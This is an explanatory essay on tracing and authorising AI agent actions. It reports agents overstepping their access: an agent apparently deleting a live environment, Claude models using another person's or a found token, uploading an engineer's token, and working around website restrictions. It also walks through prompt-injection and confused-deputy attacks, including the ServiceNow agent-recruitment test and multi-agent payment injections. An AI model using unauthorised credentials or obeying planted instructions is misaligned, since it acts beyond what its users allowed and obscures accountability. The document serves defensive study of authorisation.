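Amazon has a good argument. An engineer or a badly written script with the same role could have run the same command. If the role had lacked permission to delete the environment, neither Kiro nor anyone else could have used it to do so. A company that wants to avoid a repeat should fix the role whatever it thinks of Kiro, and on that view Amazon's response was sensible. Peer review also adds a second person's check before an engineer can change the live system, although Amazon doesn't say whether the reviewer examines each change or only the grant of access.

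But the argument explains why the deletion was possible, while the Financial Times had reported on who chose it. Any tool with that role could have deleted the environment, but an engineer might well have looked for a smaller repair first. If Kiro picked the deletion from several options, the agent's judgement was part of the cause, along with the permissions. In its post, Amazon disputes the newspaper's explanation but doesn't say whether Kiro issued the command. Calling the involvement of AI tools a coincidence comes close to admitting that they were involved.

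"User error" is also ambiguous. The user might be whoever configured the role, or the engineer who let Kiro work unattended. If Kiro asked for authorisation, as it does by default, an engineer approved the deletion. Otherwise, someone had configured it not to ask, or the default had failed. Who is responsible and what needs fixing depend on which of these happened.

The public evidence isn't enough to classify the deletion. If the engineers told Kiro to fix the issue by whatever means it thought best, the deletion was within its discretion. If they approved that specific step, they instructed the deletion. If the company had meant to rule out such deletions and the role allowed them by mistake, Kiro acted beyond its intended authority, though within its technical permissions. The phrase "broader permissions than expected" may point to this last case. The prompts, the approval record and the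 role's intended settings would probably show which case applies. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, according to TechRadar.

Amazon faced a similar dispute in March 2026 over outages in its online shop. It said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that its systems had let a user error in an engineering team spread further than it should have. It also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions. However, Fortune relayed reports that internal documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about them. The deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to protect the company's tools. Drafts are worth keeping because, in either case, someone who later read only the final document would not know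 that anyone had considered AI a factor.

This also affects anyone who compiles incidents from public reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 disclosed events and, for each one, separately labels the agent's causal role, the mechanism and the outcome, allowing for missing information. Separate labels suit the Kiro case because with a single "cause" field, a compiler would have to choose between the agent and the permissions. A generative AI system acted in 336 of the records, and 81 of those involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this 24% reflects what they collected, which includes many research demonstrations, and isn't an estimate of how risky agents are in use.

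### Credentials that nobody handed over

Reviewers usually list the people and programs able to use a credential by starting with whoever received it. That list will miss an agent that finds a credential and uses it. Suppose Alice's agent lacks permission to merge two records and uses an access token that her colleague Bob left in a shared folder. The database will log the merge under "bob", but Bob has never run an agent, and nothing in his sessions will explain the entry.

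In *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, a video about Anthropic's February 2026 system card (the document published with a new model), Claudius Papirus describes an internal test in which Claude had to submit a code change but wasn't logged in. Claude used another person's access token instead of asking the user for credentials. In another case, it used a chat token it had found on the machine.

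Anthropic's engineering post describes further cases from an internal log of agent misbehaviour. One agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted changes to a production database. Anthropic attributes these to an overeager model that took initiative in ways the user hadn't intended. The uploaded token creates a different problem for an investigator, because once it is on a shared system, more people and programs may be able to act in the engineer's name. The investigator therefore has to list the places where copies of a credential might be, as well as its authorised users.

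Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude also worked around restrictions on outside websites to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these and related cases minimal, and withheld details partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the sites. Such cases may not involve a found credential, but they raise the same difficulty for a reviewer who assumes that an agent has only the access somebody granted it.

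An agent that uses a token it found may still be doing the task its user set. Alice might have asked for the merge that the agent made with Bob's token, and merging might have been the right thing to do. The act still belongs in a separate category, because Alice's instruction doesn't give the agent Bob's permission. To identify such an act, the investigator has to know where the agent got the token. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording how an agent gained access to each tool, and their examples include credentials from the user, credentials from the developer and an account the agent created itself. That list should also include credentials the agent found.

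### How many firms can trace an agent's action

Most firms seem unsure that they could reconstruct events this way, although the surveys measure confidence rather than performance. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025, and 28% said they could reliably trace agent actions "to a human or system across all environments". Strata Identity, which sells identity software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

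Because the question included the words "or system", a firm that can trace every deletion to a service account, but not to anyone who set the agent running, could truthfully count itself among the 28%. On its own website, Strata Identity describes the same figure as the share that can trace actions to "a human sponsor", which the original question doesn't support. On these answers, the share of firms that can reliably trace actions to a person everywhere is at most 28% and may be much lower, though some of the remaining 72% may be able to do so in most of their systems.

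In the survey that the alliance ran for Aembit in January 2026, with 228 responses, a more encouraging 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to "the underlying context or initiator". But 44% agreed only somewhat and 25% strongly, and the strong agreement is close to Strata's 28%. The widely quoted figure of 68% who can't tell agents from people counts everyone who did not say they could distinguish them "very clearly", so it includes firms that can do so fairly well. Much of the apparent conflict between these numbers comes from the wording.

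Arkose Labs, which sells defences against bots and online fraud, asked 300 business leaders a slightly different question in February 2026. Stevenson's *97% of Enterprises Expect a Major AI Agent Security Incident*, the company's own report on the survey, says that 26% were very confident they could definitively prove that an AI agent had caused a security or fraud incident. Alice's company would also need to know whose agent it was and what she had told it. All three sponsors benefit if firms feel unprepared, and none of the surveys gave respondents an actual incident to reconstruct. Still, only about a quarter of respondents in each survey were strongly confident, which makes it hard to believe that reliable tracing is common.

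Aembit's survey also asked who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. Of the respondents, 28% named security or IT teams, 25% named development or engineering teams, and 18% named business or product owners. 9% said that several teams share responsibility, and 15% were unsure. Only 6% named the person who had set the agent to work, although at many firms the log shows that person's name.

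## The confused deputy problem in chains of agents

A log can show Alice as the author of a change that neither she nor her agent set out to make. Suppose a stranger fills in her company's contact form, and the text ends up in the notes field of a customer record. Alice's agent reads the notes while looking for duplicate records, mistakes a sentence in them for an instruction, and raises the stranger's credit limit. The database logs the change under "alice". The stranger has no database account, so searching the log won't reveal who wanted the change.

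An agent in this position is a *confused deputy*, a program led to use one party's authority for another party's purposes. The problem is decades older than AI agents, and the original case is still the clearest.

### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), an account of a "nearly true" incident from around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The incident involved a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form the machine can run.

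1. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. Users could run it, and could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
2. Tymshare's staff wanted statistics on which features of the language people used, so they made the compiler write these to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write files in its own directory.
3. SYSX also contained BILL, the billing records.
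4. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The system found that the compiler had a licence and allowed the request, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Nobody had broken in or guessed a password. Hardy asks "Who is to blame?" and has trouble finding anyone. The programmers could have stopped the compiler from writing outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. They could have blocked debugging output to SYSX, but that name didn't exist when they wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to the directory. Blocking only BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. In Hardy's view, the code was correct until somebody added the licence.

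The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence, and no way to specify which one a request should use. Security engineers call this kind of permission *ambient authority*. A program with ambient authority requests an operation on a file without specifying on whose behalf, and the system allows the request if any of the program's permissions covers it.

Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let a program "switch hats". The compiler could ask to open the debugging file on the user's authority alone, so a request for BILL would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two hats, and other things besides files needed protecting. Hardy came to think the underlying mistake was treating the name of a file and the permission to write it as separate things.

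### An agent as the deputy

The stranger's note is a case of *prompt injection*, in which someone places instructions in material that an AI model will read, such as an email, a web page or a customer record. The model receives Alice's request, the developer's standing instructions and the note as one long text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. Any request it then sends carries Alice's token. The database confirms that Alice may change credit limits and makes the change.

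*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) lists three differences from Hardy's case. An agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt. Authority is spread across people, companies, agents and services. The hostile request arrives inside a document, whereas Hardy's user gave the compiler a file name through the proper channel. This last difference matters a great deal for attribution. Tymshare could look for whoever had run the compiler at that moment, but the same search here would lead to Alice, who ran the agent, rather than to the stranger. To find the stranger, an investigator needs the note as it stood when the agent read it and a record of how it got there.

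Whoever wrote such text may be honest. If a colleague wrote "duplicate, please delete" in a record last year and Alice's agent now obeys it, the colleague has caused a deletion under Alice's name without knowing the agent existed.

In a second version of the problem, the agent's own user gives the instruction. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that uses permissions its user lacks to reach something the user may not reach. One example is the finance agent that could look up salaries for Bob because it held the chief financial officer's token.

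Limiting the agent to the permissions of whoever is asking solves the problem with the salaries, but it doesn't help Alice, whose agent already uses only her permissions. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), a draft problem statement for an internet standards group, calls an agent that inherits all of a person's permissions an "over-privileged deputy", because anyone who takes control of the agent can do everything the person could.

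Unlike a stolen credential, a confused deputy's credential never leaves its proper place. To guard against a thief who copies Alice's token and uses it elsewhere, the company can use short-lived tokens, tokens tied to a secret key, or an alarm for unfamiliar addresses. None of these catches the request prompted by the stranger's note, because it comes from Alice's laptop, with the right key, in the middle of a job she asked for.

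A confused deputy also differs from an agent that is disobedient in the ordinary sense. The agent that merged two records with Bob's token was pursuing Alice's goal by means she hadn't allowed, and no outsider was involved. When an agent is a confused deputy, its act serves someone else's wishes. The transcript can often distinguish the two cases because it shows whether the idea came from something the agent had read.

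### When one agent asks another

Many systems divide work among several agents and give each one only the access its job requires. This should limit the damage any one agent can do. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails doesn't need permission to make payments. The protection fails if that agent can ask another one to make a payment.

Surapani and colleagues describe such a failure. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had only asked it to read and summarise. The finance agent has permission to pay, so it calls the payment service with a valid credential. The service correctly identifies its caller and makes the payment. The checks at each handover cover only whether the next party is able to act, not whether the request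 was entitled to use that ability.

According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the failure depends on the receiving agent treating an upstream request as sanctioned. Language models seem to do this readily. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) found that every model it tested carried out a harmful command when another agent asked for it.

Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni demonstrated the problem in software from ServiceNow, which many companies use to handle support tickets. He set up two of its ready-made Now Assist agents for an administrator. One could read and summarise tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He then filed a ticket with instructions for an agent in its description, using the account of a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. When the administrator asked for help with the ticket, the agent that read it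 recruited the more powerful one, which opened a confidential ticket and copied its contents into the user's ticket, where the user could read them. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator's role. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of whoever started the interaction. Here that was the administrator, so the agents used the administrator's authority to do what the ticket's author wanted. Three default settings made the recruitment possible: the default language model supported it, the product grouped agents deployed to the same channel into one team, and it marked each agent as discoverable by the others.

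ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Costello more or less agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that it "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain defaults. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks, and this was a researcher's test rather than a known theft. Still, ServiceNow's confirmation makes the test better evidence than most demonstrations.

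*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) describes laboratory experiments on a chain in which a supervisor program passed a task to a researcher, a validator and finally an executor that could change a database of emails. The experiments used 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and ran the set three times. In one attack, a routine that forged approvals replaced the validator. With no other defence, the executor carried out every unsafe task. It carried out none of them when it also had to consult an independent policy on what each task allowed, even though the approvals were still forged.

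The 100% failure rate is less alarming than it sounds, because the attack was designed to exclude the validator's judgement. Safin and colleagues also tried planting a fabricated approval in a document that the researcher retrieved, which is closer to what an outsider could do. The validator, this time a real language model, approved no unsafe tasks even in the undefended system, but it became so overcautious that it blocked 59% of the legitimate ones.

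*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared four popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. The researchers hid a request in a project summary. One agent extracted the request and passed it to a second agent, which had permission to read a protected file. In all four toolkits, the second agent read the file and disclosed the secret in its report. The attack failed in all four after the researchers added a check that the agent making the request had the right to delegate it.

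The model was gpt-4o-mini, a small one from 2024, and a current model might well refuse more often. But the repair didn't rely on a better model, and it worked the same way across four quite different pieces of software. The protected versions included checks that the researchers wrote themselves, so the result doesn't mean the toolkits are safe by default.

### The intersection rule

The usual remedy is a rule about what authority an agent has at the end of a chain:

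```
effective authority = grant 1 ∩ grant 2 ∩ ... ∩ grant n
```

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, meaning what all the grants have in common. An action is allowed only if every grant in the chain allows it, so no handover can add authority. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) states the same limit as an upper bound and correctly describes it as established. Reece's draft proposes a related test, in which both the agent's authority and the person's entitlements must permit the action.

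Suppose Carol, a finance manager at Alice's company, is allowed to approve payments up to $50,000. She uses an invoice agent that is allowed to pay up to $2,000. When it needs a supplier's history, it queries a lookup agent that is only allowed to read records. But the IT department was in a hurry and ran the lookup agent under an old service account that can pay up to $10,000.

An invoice contains text that leads the invoice agent to request a payment of $9,000. The invoice agent can't pay that much, so it asks the lookup agent, which calls the payment system. Whether the payment goes through depends on whose permissions the payment system checks.

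| Permissions checked | Highest payment allowed | The $9,000 request |
|---|---|---|
| Service account only | $10,000 | Paid |
| Service account and Carol | $10,000 | Paid |
| Service account, Carol and invoice agent | $2,000 | Refused |
| All of these and the lookup agent's own grant | None | Refused |

Adding Carol to the check would not stop the $9,000 payment, because she could have made it herself. But she had not given the invoice agent that power. A log entry such as "lookup agent, for Carol" would look legitimate and name both correctly, even though the payment exceeded what she had delegated.

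Under the full rule, the lookup agent can't make any payments, whatever its service account allows. If the company wants it to make payments, someone has to authorize that in a grant, and that person can later explain the decision.

To apply the rule, the payment system must have access to all the grants, either from the request or from a shared record, and be able to compare them. Comparing $2,000 with $50,000 is easy, but deciding whether "routine supplier invoices" falls within "payments needed for the Leeds office" is much harder. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that any such narrowing needs an ordering of permissions, and that the ordering still differs from one field to the next.

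Applied too literally, the rule would also forbid ordinary business. Carol has no permission to move money between banks, but a payment gateway does, and she can properly ask it to pay a supplier. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) therefore considers what the requester was entitled to *cause*, rather than what the requester could do directly. It also exempts the deputy's own housekeeping, such as the compiler's statistics, which no user had requested. A programmer can mark which of a compiler's writes are housekeeping, but an agent decides its steps as it goes, so it may be unclear whether a given step served the request or the agent's own upkeep.

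### Payments the rule lets through

Suppose the company moves the lookup agent to a better account and deliberately lets it pay up to $2,000. A false invoice then leads the agents to pay $1,900 to the wrong supplier. The payment goes through because Carol's grant and both agents' grants cover that amount. The lower limit reduces the possible loss, but the agents can still be misled. Reece's draft acknowledges that limits on delegated authority don't stop an agent from misusing authority it legitimately holds, and gives prompt injection as the example.

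Ten such payments would come to $19,000, and each would pass, because a cap on each payment does not limit the total. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar case in which a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the main agent gives two purchasing agents permission to buy one each. Both stay within their limits, and the user gets two items. The same can happen with a single agent that retries after a timeout without detecting that its original order went through.

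Both gaps can be narrowed. A grant can list the payees, and a shared record can keep a running total. Zhou and Zhang stress that the system must check the remaining allowance and reserve part of it in one indivisible step, or two agents can both claim the last item. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose tying a person's approval to the exact transaction, including the payee, so that any later change voids the approval. (Their company, ChainIT, sells the system they describe.) This would stop someone from swapping the bank details after Carol approved the payment. It wouldn't help if the invoice details were already false when she saw them, and with hundreds of invoices she may stop checking.

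A formal result suggests that some of the gap will remain. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor outside the model that checks each action against a grant, which can only shrink as agents pass it on. The grant covers the purpose, the kinds of data, the operations and the destinations. In 45 tasks containing planted hostile instructions, one open model proposed the attacker's action 42 times and another 44 times, and the monitor blocked every attempt. In a test of 90 runs with several turns each, the monitor cut the leakage rate from 84% to 20%, and the agents still completed their tasks.

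Prompt injection succeeded far more often against these models than against Safin and colleagues' validator, which was assigned to scrutinize what it received. This difference is a good reason not to quote any single figure as the success rate of prompt injection.

Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. For example, an agent that is allowed to comment on a public code repository could post a secret in a comment, and the monitor would have to read the comment to catch it.

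### Capabilities, narrowed tokens and intermediaries

Hardy's solution was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for STAT. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* show how this works on a modern system. The program that launches the compiler opens the debugging file and passes the open file along, so the compiler never looks up a name. This prevents the attack because a user who can't open BILL has no open file to pass.

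Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems and access control systems are fundamentally different, after years of argument over whether capabilities were just another way of writing down permissions. They also gave what they describe as the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks in a programming language.

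Surapani and colleagues claim that the confused deputy cannot arise under strict capability rules, because untrusted text has no channel to unrelated authority. This protection does not extend to misuse of the authority the agent was given for its task. If Carol gives an agent one capability to pay invoice 1182 and another to email the supplier, no text can make it pay invoice 1183, but a planted sentence might still cause it to put Carol's price limits in the email. They also found no agent framework that enforces the rules from end to end.

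An *attenuated token* fits more easily into existing systems. Its holder can add restrictions before passing it on, such as a lower limit or an earlier expiry, and in a sound design the next holder cannot remove them. The invoice agent could pass on a token that only allows reading one supplier's history. In October 2025 South listed the lack of clear mechanisms for this among the open problems of agent identity. In a draft of August 2026, Reece still found none in wide use that works between organisations.

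*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tests a chain of four parties that handles a medical reimbursement and passes along a record of the original authorisation. The system rejected 14 of 15 kinds of tampering. It accepted an added permission in one isolated test, because the software checked that the right parties appeared in the right order but didn't compare what each was allowed to do.

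In a separate, more alarming experiment, all the parties that handled the record sealed it with the same secret key. The hospital's agent changed the authorised maximum from €120 to €9,000, resealed the record, and passed every check, including the insurer's. The seal showed only that someone with the key had made the record. Safin and colleagues found much the same. When they gave their attacker the signing key, checking signatures made no difference, and only the independent policy stopped the unsafe acts. Keeping the originator's own signature on the record would have exposed the hospital's change.

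A credential can also omit restrictions that the user set. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential with only the permission "may send mail". The mail service can verify that credential and still deliver the summary to anyone.

The third approach keeps credentials away from agents altogether. An agent sends its request to an intermediary, which checks the request and, if it passes, uses the credential itself. This suits older services that accept only passwords. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) tests an intermediary that also issues narrowed tokens. Without it, a compromised helper agent with a shared credential could take all 8,100 actions possible in a simulated company. With it, the agent could take an average of 1.5 across 2,000 random scenarios. The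 size of the drop means little, because Dantuluri and Sundi chose the size of the company and both work for a vendor in this market. The more useful finding is that the number of actions the agent could take depended on its task and no longer grew with the company.

But an intermediary is also a very powerful deputy, since it holds everyone's credentials. If it checks only whether it may make a payment, and not whether the requesting agent may, it repeats the compiler's mistake on a larger scale. It can also make attribution harder, because the payment service may log every request under the intermediary's name. The intermediary would then have the only record of which agent made each request and for whom.

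For a company with a mix of old and new software, an intermediary is probably the quickest improvement, and narrowed tokens are the better choice where the receiving service can check them. Neither offers much protection if the agent can reach the resource another way. Reece's draft assumes that the delegated authority is the agent's only route to the resource, but an agent running on Alice's laptop may have a tightly restricted token and still be able to use her open browser session.

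### Who answers for the deputy

If the text was malicious, the person who wrote it is the natural one to blame. In the ServiceNow test, the company could have found that person easily because the ticket came from a logged-in user. When the text comes from an email or a web page, the company may be unable to identify or pursue the writer. The colleague who wrote "duplicate, please delete" for human readers did nothing wrong.

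The user is the least accountable, although the action is usually logged under the user's name. The administrator in the ServiceNow case asked for help with a ticket, which is what the product is for. Carol would be more accountable if she had turned off an approval step, or had given the agent her own login for a job that needed only read access. Even then, she could not have known that the lookup agent's account had permission to make payments.

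That was up to Carol's employer, the deployer. Surapani and colleagues assign operational responsibility to the organisation that configures the agents, chooses their tools and supplies their credentials. AppOmni's advice, also mostly for deployers, is to keep powerful agents in separate teams from those that read outside text, and to require a person to approve the riskier actions. A deployer can do these things without waiting for a better model, so it owes an explanation if it doesn't.

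The designer of the permission check also bears some responsibility. AppOmni reports that ServiceNow puts agents in the same team by default, often without users realising it. A customer who never saw the setting didn't really choose it. ServiceNow documented the behaviour after Costello's report, so customers who have read the documentation now bear some of the responsibility, but the company is still responsible for choosing the default. Whoever built Carol's payment system is likewise responsible for making it check only the account that calls it, and not anything earlier in the chain.

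Hardy's account supports looking at whoever last added authority. The compiler became dangerous when someone gave it the licence, just as the lookup agent became dangerous when someone gave it an account that could pay. In defence of the person who gave the compiler its licence, Hardy adds that they would have had to examine every situation in which it wrote a file to foresee the trouble. Nobody could list those situations for an agent, because it chooses its actions as it goes. It is still reasonable to ask the person in IT why an agent meant only for reading could pay $10,000, but nobody can answer unless the company recorded who attached the permission and why.

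## Emerging standards for agent identity

A payment system needs a name for everyone in a chain before it can compare their grants. Standards bodies spent much of 2026 working on those names and on token formats that can carry several at once. Progress has been uneven, partly because "the agent" can refer to several things.

### What an identity could name

When a database logs "records-agent-7, for Alice", "records-agent-7" could refer to the product her company bought, one version of it, or the copy that started running at 13:52 on Tuesday. The database may also need to identify the deployer (the company) and the person represented (Alice).

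Each name has a different use. A bank that distrusts a product can block it by name. The version matters if the agent began making more mistakes after an update, although a supplier can also change the model behind an agent without changing the product's version number. An investigator can use the name of the running copy to find the right transcript. A customer who wants compensation needs to know who deployed the agent.

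The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and many other internet standards, hasn't settled whether the "client_id" field in an OAuth token identifies a piece of software or a particular instance of that software. Two working groups discussed the assumptions behind the field in a joint session at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that people had not always been precise about this distinction. It matters more once an agent can start a helper, because the service that the helper calls may receive only the identifier of the software that the agent and helper share.

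McGuinness (2026) explains in a draft on agent instances that an agent platform registers one client_id and runs many agents under it, one for each user session or task. If one agent out of five thousand misbehaves, a service that blocks the client_id also blocks the other 4,999.

The blog post *Client instances are actors not new clients* tries to define a client instance. An instance could be a container that started 90 seconds ago with its own temporary key, a copy of a desktop application on one laptop, or a sub-agent that another agent started for a narrow task. Neither a single request nor a user's session is an instance. The post proposes recording the instance as an actor and keeping the client_id for the software. A related IETF draft (2026) adds that both the server that issues tokens and the service that receives them need to identify the instance.

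Naming each instance would help distinguish between two runs of Alice's agent on the same Tuesday. But a container that existed for 90 seconds is hard to investigate a month later, so its name is useful only if the platform recorded what ran under it.

These proposals are all individual drafts or posts, which anyone can write. An IETF working group may later adopt a draft and take over editing it, and the IETF's leadership reviews the result before publication. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, warns that discussion in the OAuth group does not make a proposal a standard. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts for that group alone.

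### Identities for running software

A *workload* is a running piece of software, such as the process in which Alice's agent runs. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a published open specification for giving workloads names and cryptographic keys. A SPIFFE name looks like a web address:

```
spiffe://company.example/agents/records
```

The part before the first single slash is the trust domain, meaning the systems that rely on the same issuer. The company chooses the rest. Software on the same machine as the agent checks facts about the agent's process, such as which account started it, and the issuer then gives the process a short-lived certificate or signed token. This means nobody has to paste a key into the agent's settings. SPIRE is a widely used program that runs these checks and issues the credentials.

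The certificate shows that the company's issuer recognises this process as its records agent. It doesn't identify Alice or record what she asked for. If two copies of the agent run under the same name, the certificate may not distinguish them. It also isn't evidence that the agent is behaving properly, because an agent that has just followed instructions a stranger left in a customer record still has a valid certificate.

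Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) is an IETF working group on standards for requests that pass through several systems. Its adopted drafts include one for a credential that binds a workload's name to a key and another for proving that the sender holds that key. Neither draft was finished as of July 2026. According to the IETF minutes, the group hoped to complete the credential draft before the November meeting, while the proof draft had seen little work. Brian Campbell, who presented the proof draft, saw WIMSE as operating inside a trust domain and OAuth outside it.

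An individual draft posted at the IETF in July 2026 treats an AI agent as one more workload and shows how to apply SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth to it. If the agent acts for a user, the draft calls for keeping the user's details through the whole request and recording them in the audit trail. Companies can reuse software with this approach because they already run much of it. But an administrator can roughly predict what a nightly backup job will do from its name, because it does the same thing every night. A name like "records agent" is much less informative about what the program will do next.

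### A chain inside one company

Suppose Alice asks her records agent to merge two customer records. It passes the job to a second program, the matching agent, which calls the customer database. Under the token exchange standard of Jones and colleagues, the handover can add a second layer to the "act" field:

```
{
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "scope": "records.merge",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
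    "sub": "matching-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "records-agent-7" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the innermost is the earliest, so the database can log that the matching agent made the request, that the records agent acted before it, and that both acted for Alice.

When the database decides whether to allow the merge, the standard requires it to consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Jones and colleagues call earlier actors "informational only". Even if the company has forbidden the records agent, an earlier actor, to merge anything, the database may not refuse the merge on that ground.

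This seems to contradict the intersection rule, under which every grant in the chain must allow the action. The two are compatible if the authorisation server compares the grants at each handover and writes only the narrower result into the new token. The database can then enforce the limit without looking at the history, and it doesn't need a policy for every agent that might appear in a chain. However, it has to trust that the authorisation server compared the grants. Reece notes that the rule against widening authority often exists only in the issuer's policy, where an outside service can't check it.

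The token must also include the limit. A scope such as "payments.create" would not have prevented Carol's $9,000 payment because it contains no amount. Rich Authorization Requests, a published OAuth extension, allow structured details, so a token can specify an operation and a maximum of $2,000. The payment system could then refuse the $9,000 payment based on a field it is allowed to consider.

The standard permits only identifying information inside "act", so the nested history of actors doesn't show when each handover took place or which permissions passed at each step. The earlier agents don't sign their entries either. If the same agent exchanges a token twice, the standard doesn't specify whether its name should appear once or twice.

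*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an individual draft by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), argues that token exchange has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating an actor chain. As a result, two products that both support the "act" claim can treat the same chain differently. The draft proposes six profiles that range from full to partial disclosure of the actors, and some would let the recipient verify the chain cryptographically.

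More basically, "act" need not indicate what kind of thing the actor is. The actor's name isn't a reliable guide, because a company could call an ordinary script "matching-agent" or an AI agent "batch-42". *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), also an individual draft, proposes a standard way to classify actors and represent them consistently across several types of token. Without something like it, a database can't reliably apply a rule such as "no agent may delete more than fifty records in an hour".

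### What the request was for

A *transaction token* is a short-lived signed token that accompanies a request through a company's internal services. According to the abstract in the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*, it preserves the user and workload identities and the authorisation context along the chain of calls. DeCock adds that this context includes the transaction's purpose and parameters.

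The token for Alice's merge could name the two records. If the matching agent later tried to delete a third, the database could detect that the deletion didn't match the token. This is a tighter check than the "records.merge" scope, which covers every record in the database.

The transaction tokens draft covers only one trust domain. It also can't correct a bad decision the agent made before the token existed, such as obeying a planted note. The IETF working group has adopted the draft, and the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* status page showed it in last call, the group's final round of comments, by June 2026.

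None of these tokens shows that a person approved a particular action. An individual draft called OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge tries to add proof of that approval. In DeCock's example, an agent with a valid token tries to transfer $5,000. The bank's service rejects the request and returns a signed description of the transfer, which the agent passes on unchanged to the authorisation server. The server finds the right person to ask and, if that person agrees, issues a token for that exact transfer, which the agent uses to try again.

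Here the bank decides which actions need approval, and the agent can't give the person and the bank different descriptions of the transfer. This improves on an agent asking "Shall I go ahead?" in its own chat window, where the bank can't verify the answer. But Reece points out that such evidence can establish what text the system committed to showing, not what the approver understood. And when the agent runs with the person's own credentials, nothing in the record can establish that the approver was someone other than the agent.

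### Taking the chain to another company

Now suppose the matching agent has to check a postal address with an outside firm, which has a contract with Alice's company but runs its own authorisation server. The customer database's token is no use there. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, a draft by Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), combines token exchange with an older OAuth standard to get across the boundary:

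1. The matching agent finds the address firm's authorisation server.
2. It sends its current token to its own company's server and asks for a grant addressed to the other server.
3. The company's server returns a signed grant, which might last a minute.
4. The agent presents the grant to the address firm's server.
5. That server checks the signature against a key it already trusts and issues its own access token.
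6. The agent uses the new token to check the address.

This process doesn't guarantee that the names are preserved. Both servers may add, change or remove fields, and the draft doesn't define how to represent the ones they keep. There are good reasons to allow this. Alice may have one username at her company and another at the address firm. A bank may need to send a payment gateway a customer's transaction limit without revealing that the customer has a premium account. But DeCock goes too far in writing that the second company now knows who originally authorised the request and what they were allowed to do, because it knows only what the first company's server passed on.

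The table shows Alice's merge at each step of the chain, assuming that the company uses nested actors internally and that its server sends the address firm as little information as possible.

| Information | What the customer database learns | What the address firm learns |
|---|---|---|
| Person represented | Alice | A user identifier, perhaps one that only the company can link to her |
| Program making the request | The matching agent | Perhaps only the company's application |
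| Earlier agent | The records agent, for information only | Nothing |
| Permission | Merge records | Check addresses |
| Who vouches for the request | The company's authorisation server | The company's server, then the firm's own |
| Alice's instruction | Nothing, unless a transaction token carries it | Nothing |

If the address firm receives 40,000 requests overnight, it can't tell that the records agent started them. It can bill Alice's company, and may not care about anything else. Alice's company can trace the requests to her only if it recorded which internal identity each grant replaced.

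Hiding Alice's name can be the right choice. In Flanagan's example, an agent books a flight for someone who has a medical condition and is travelling to a job interview without their employer's knowledge. If every service receives the same lasting identifier for the agent and its user, the services can piece together a great deal about that person. Flanagan also points out that a service can often confirm an agent's permission to act without learning who gave it. An identifier that changes from service to service would protect the traveller better, provided that somebody accountable can still trace it back to them after a serious incident.

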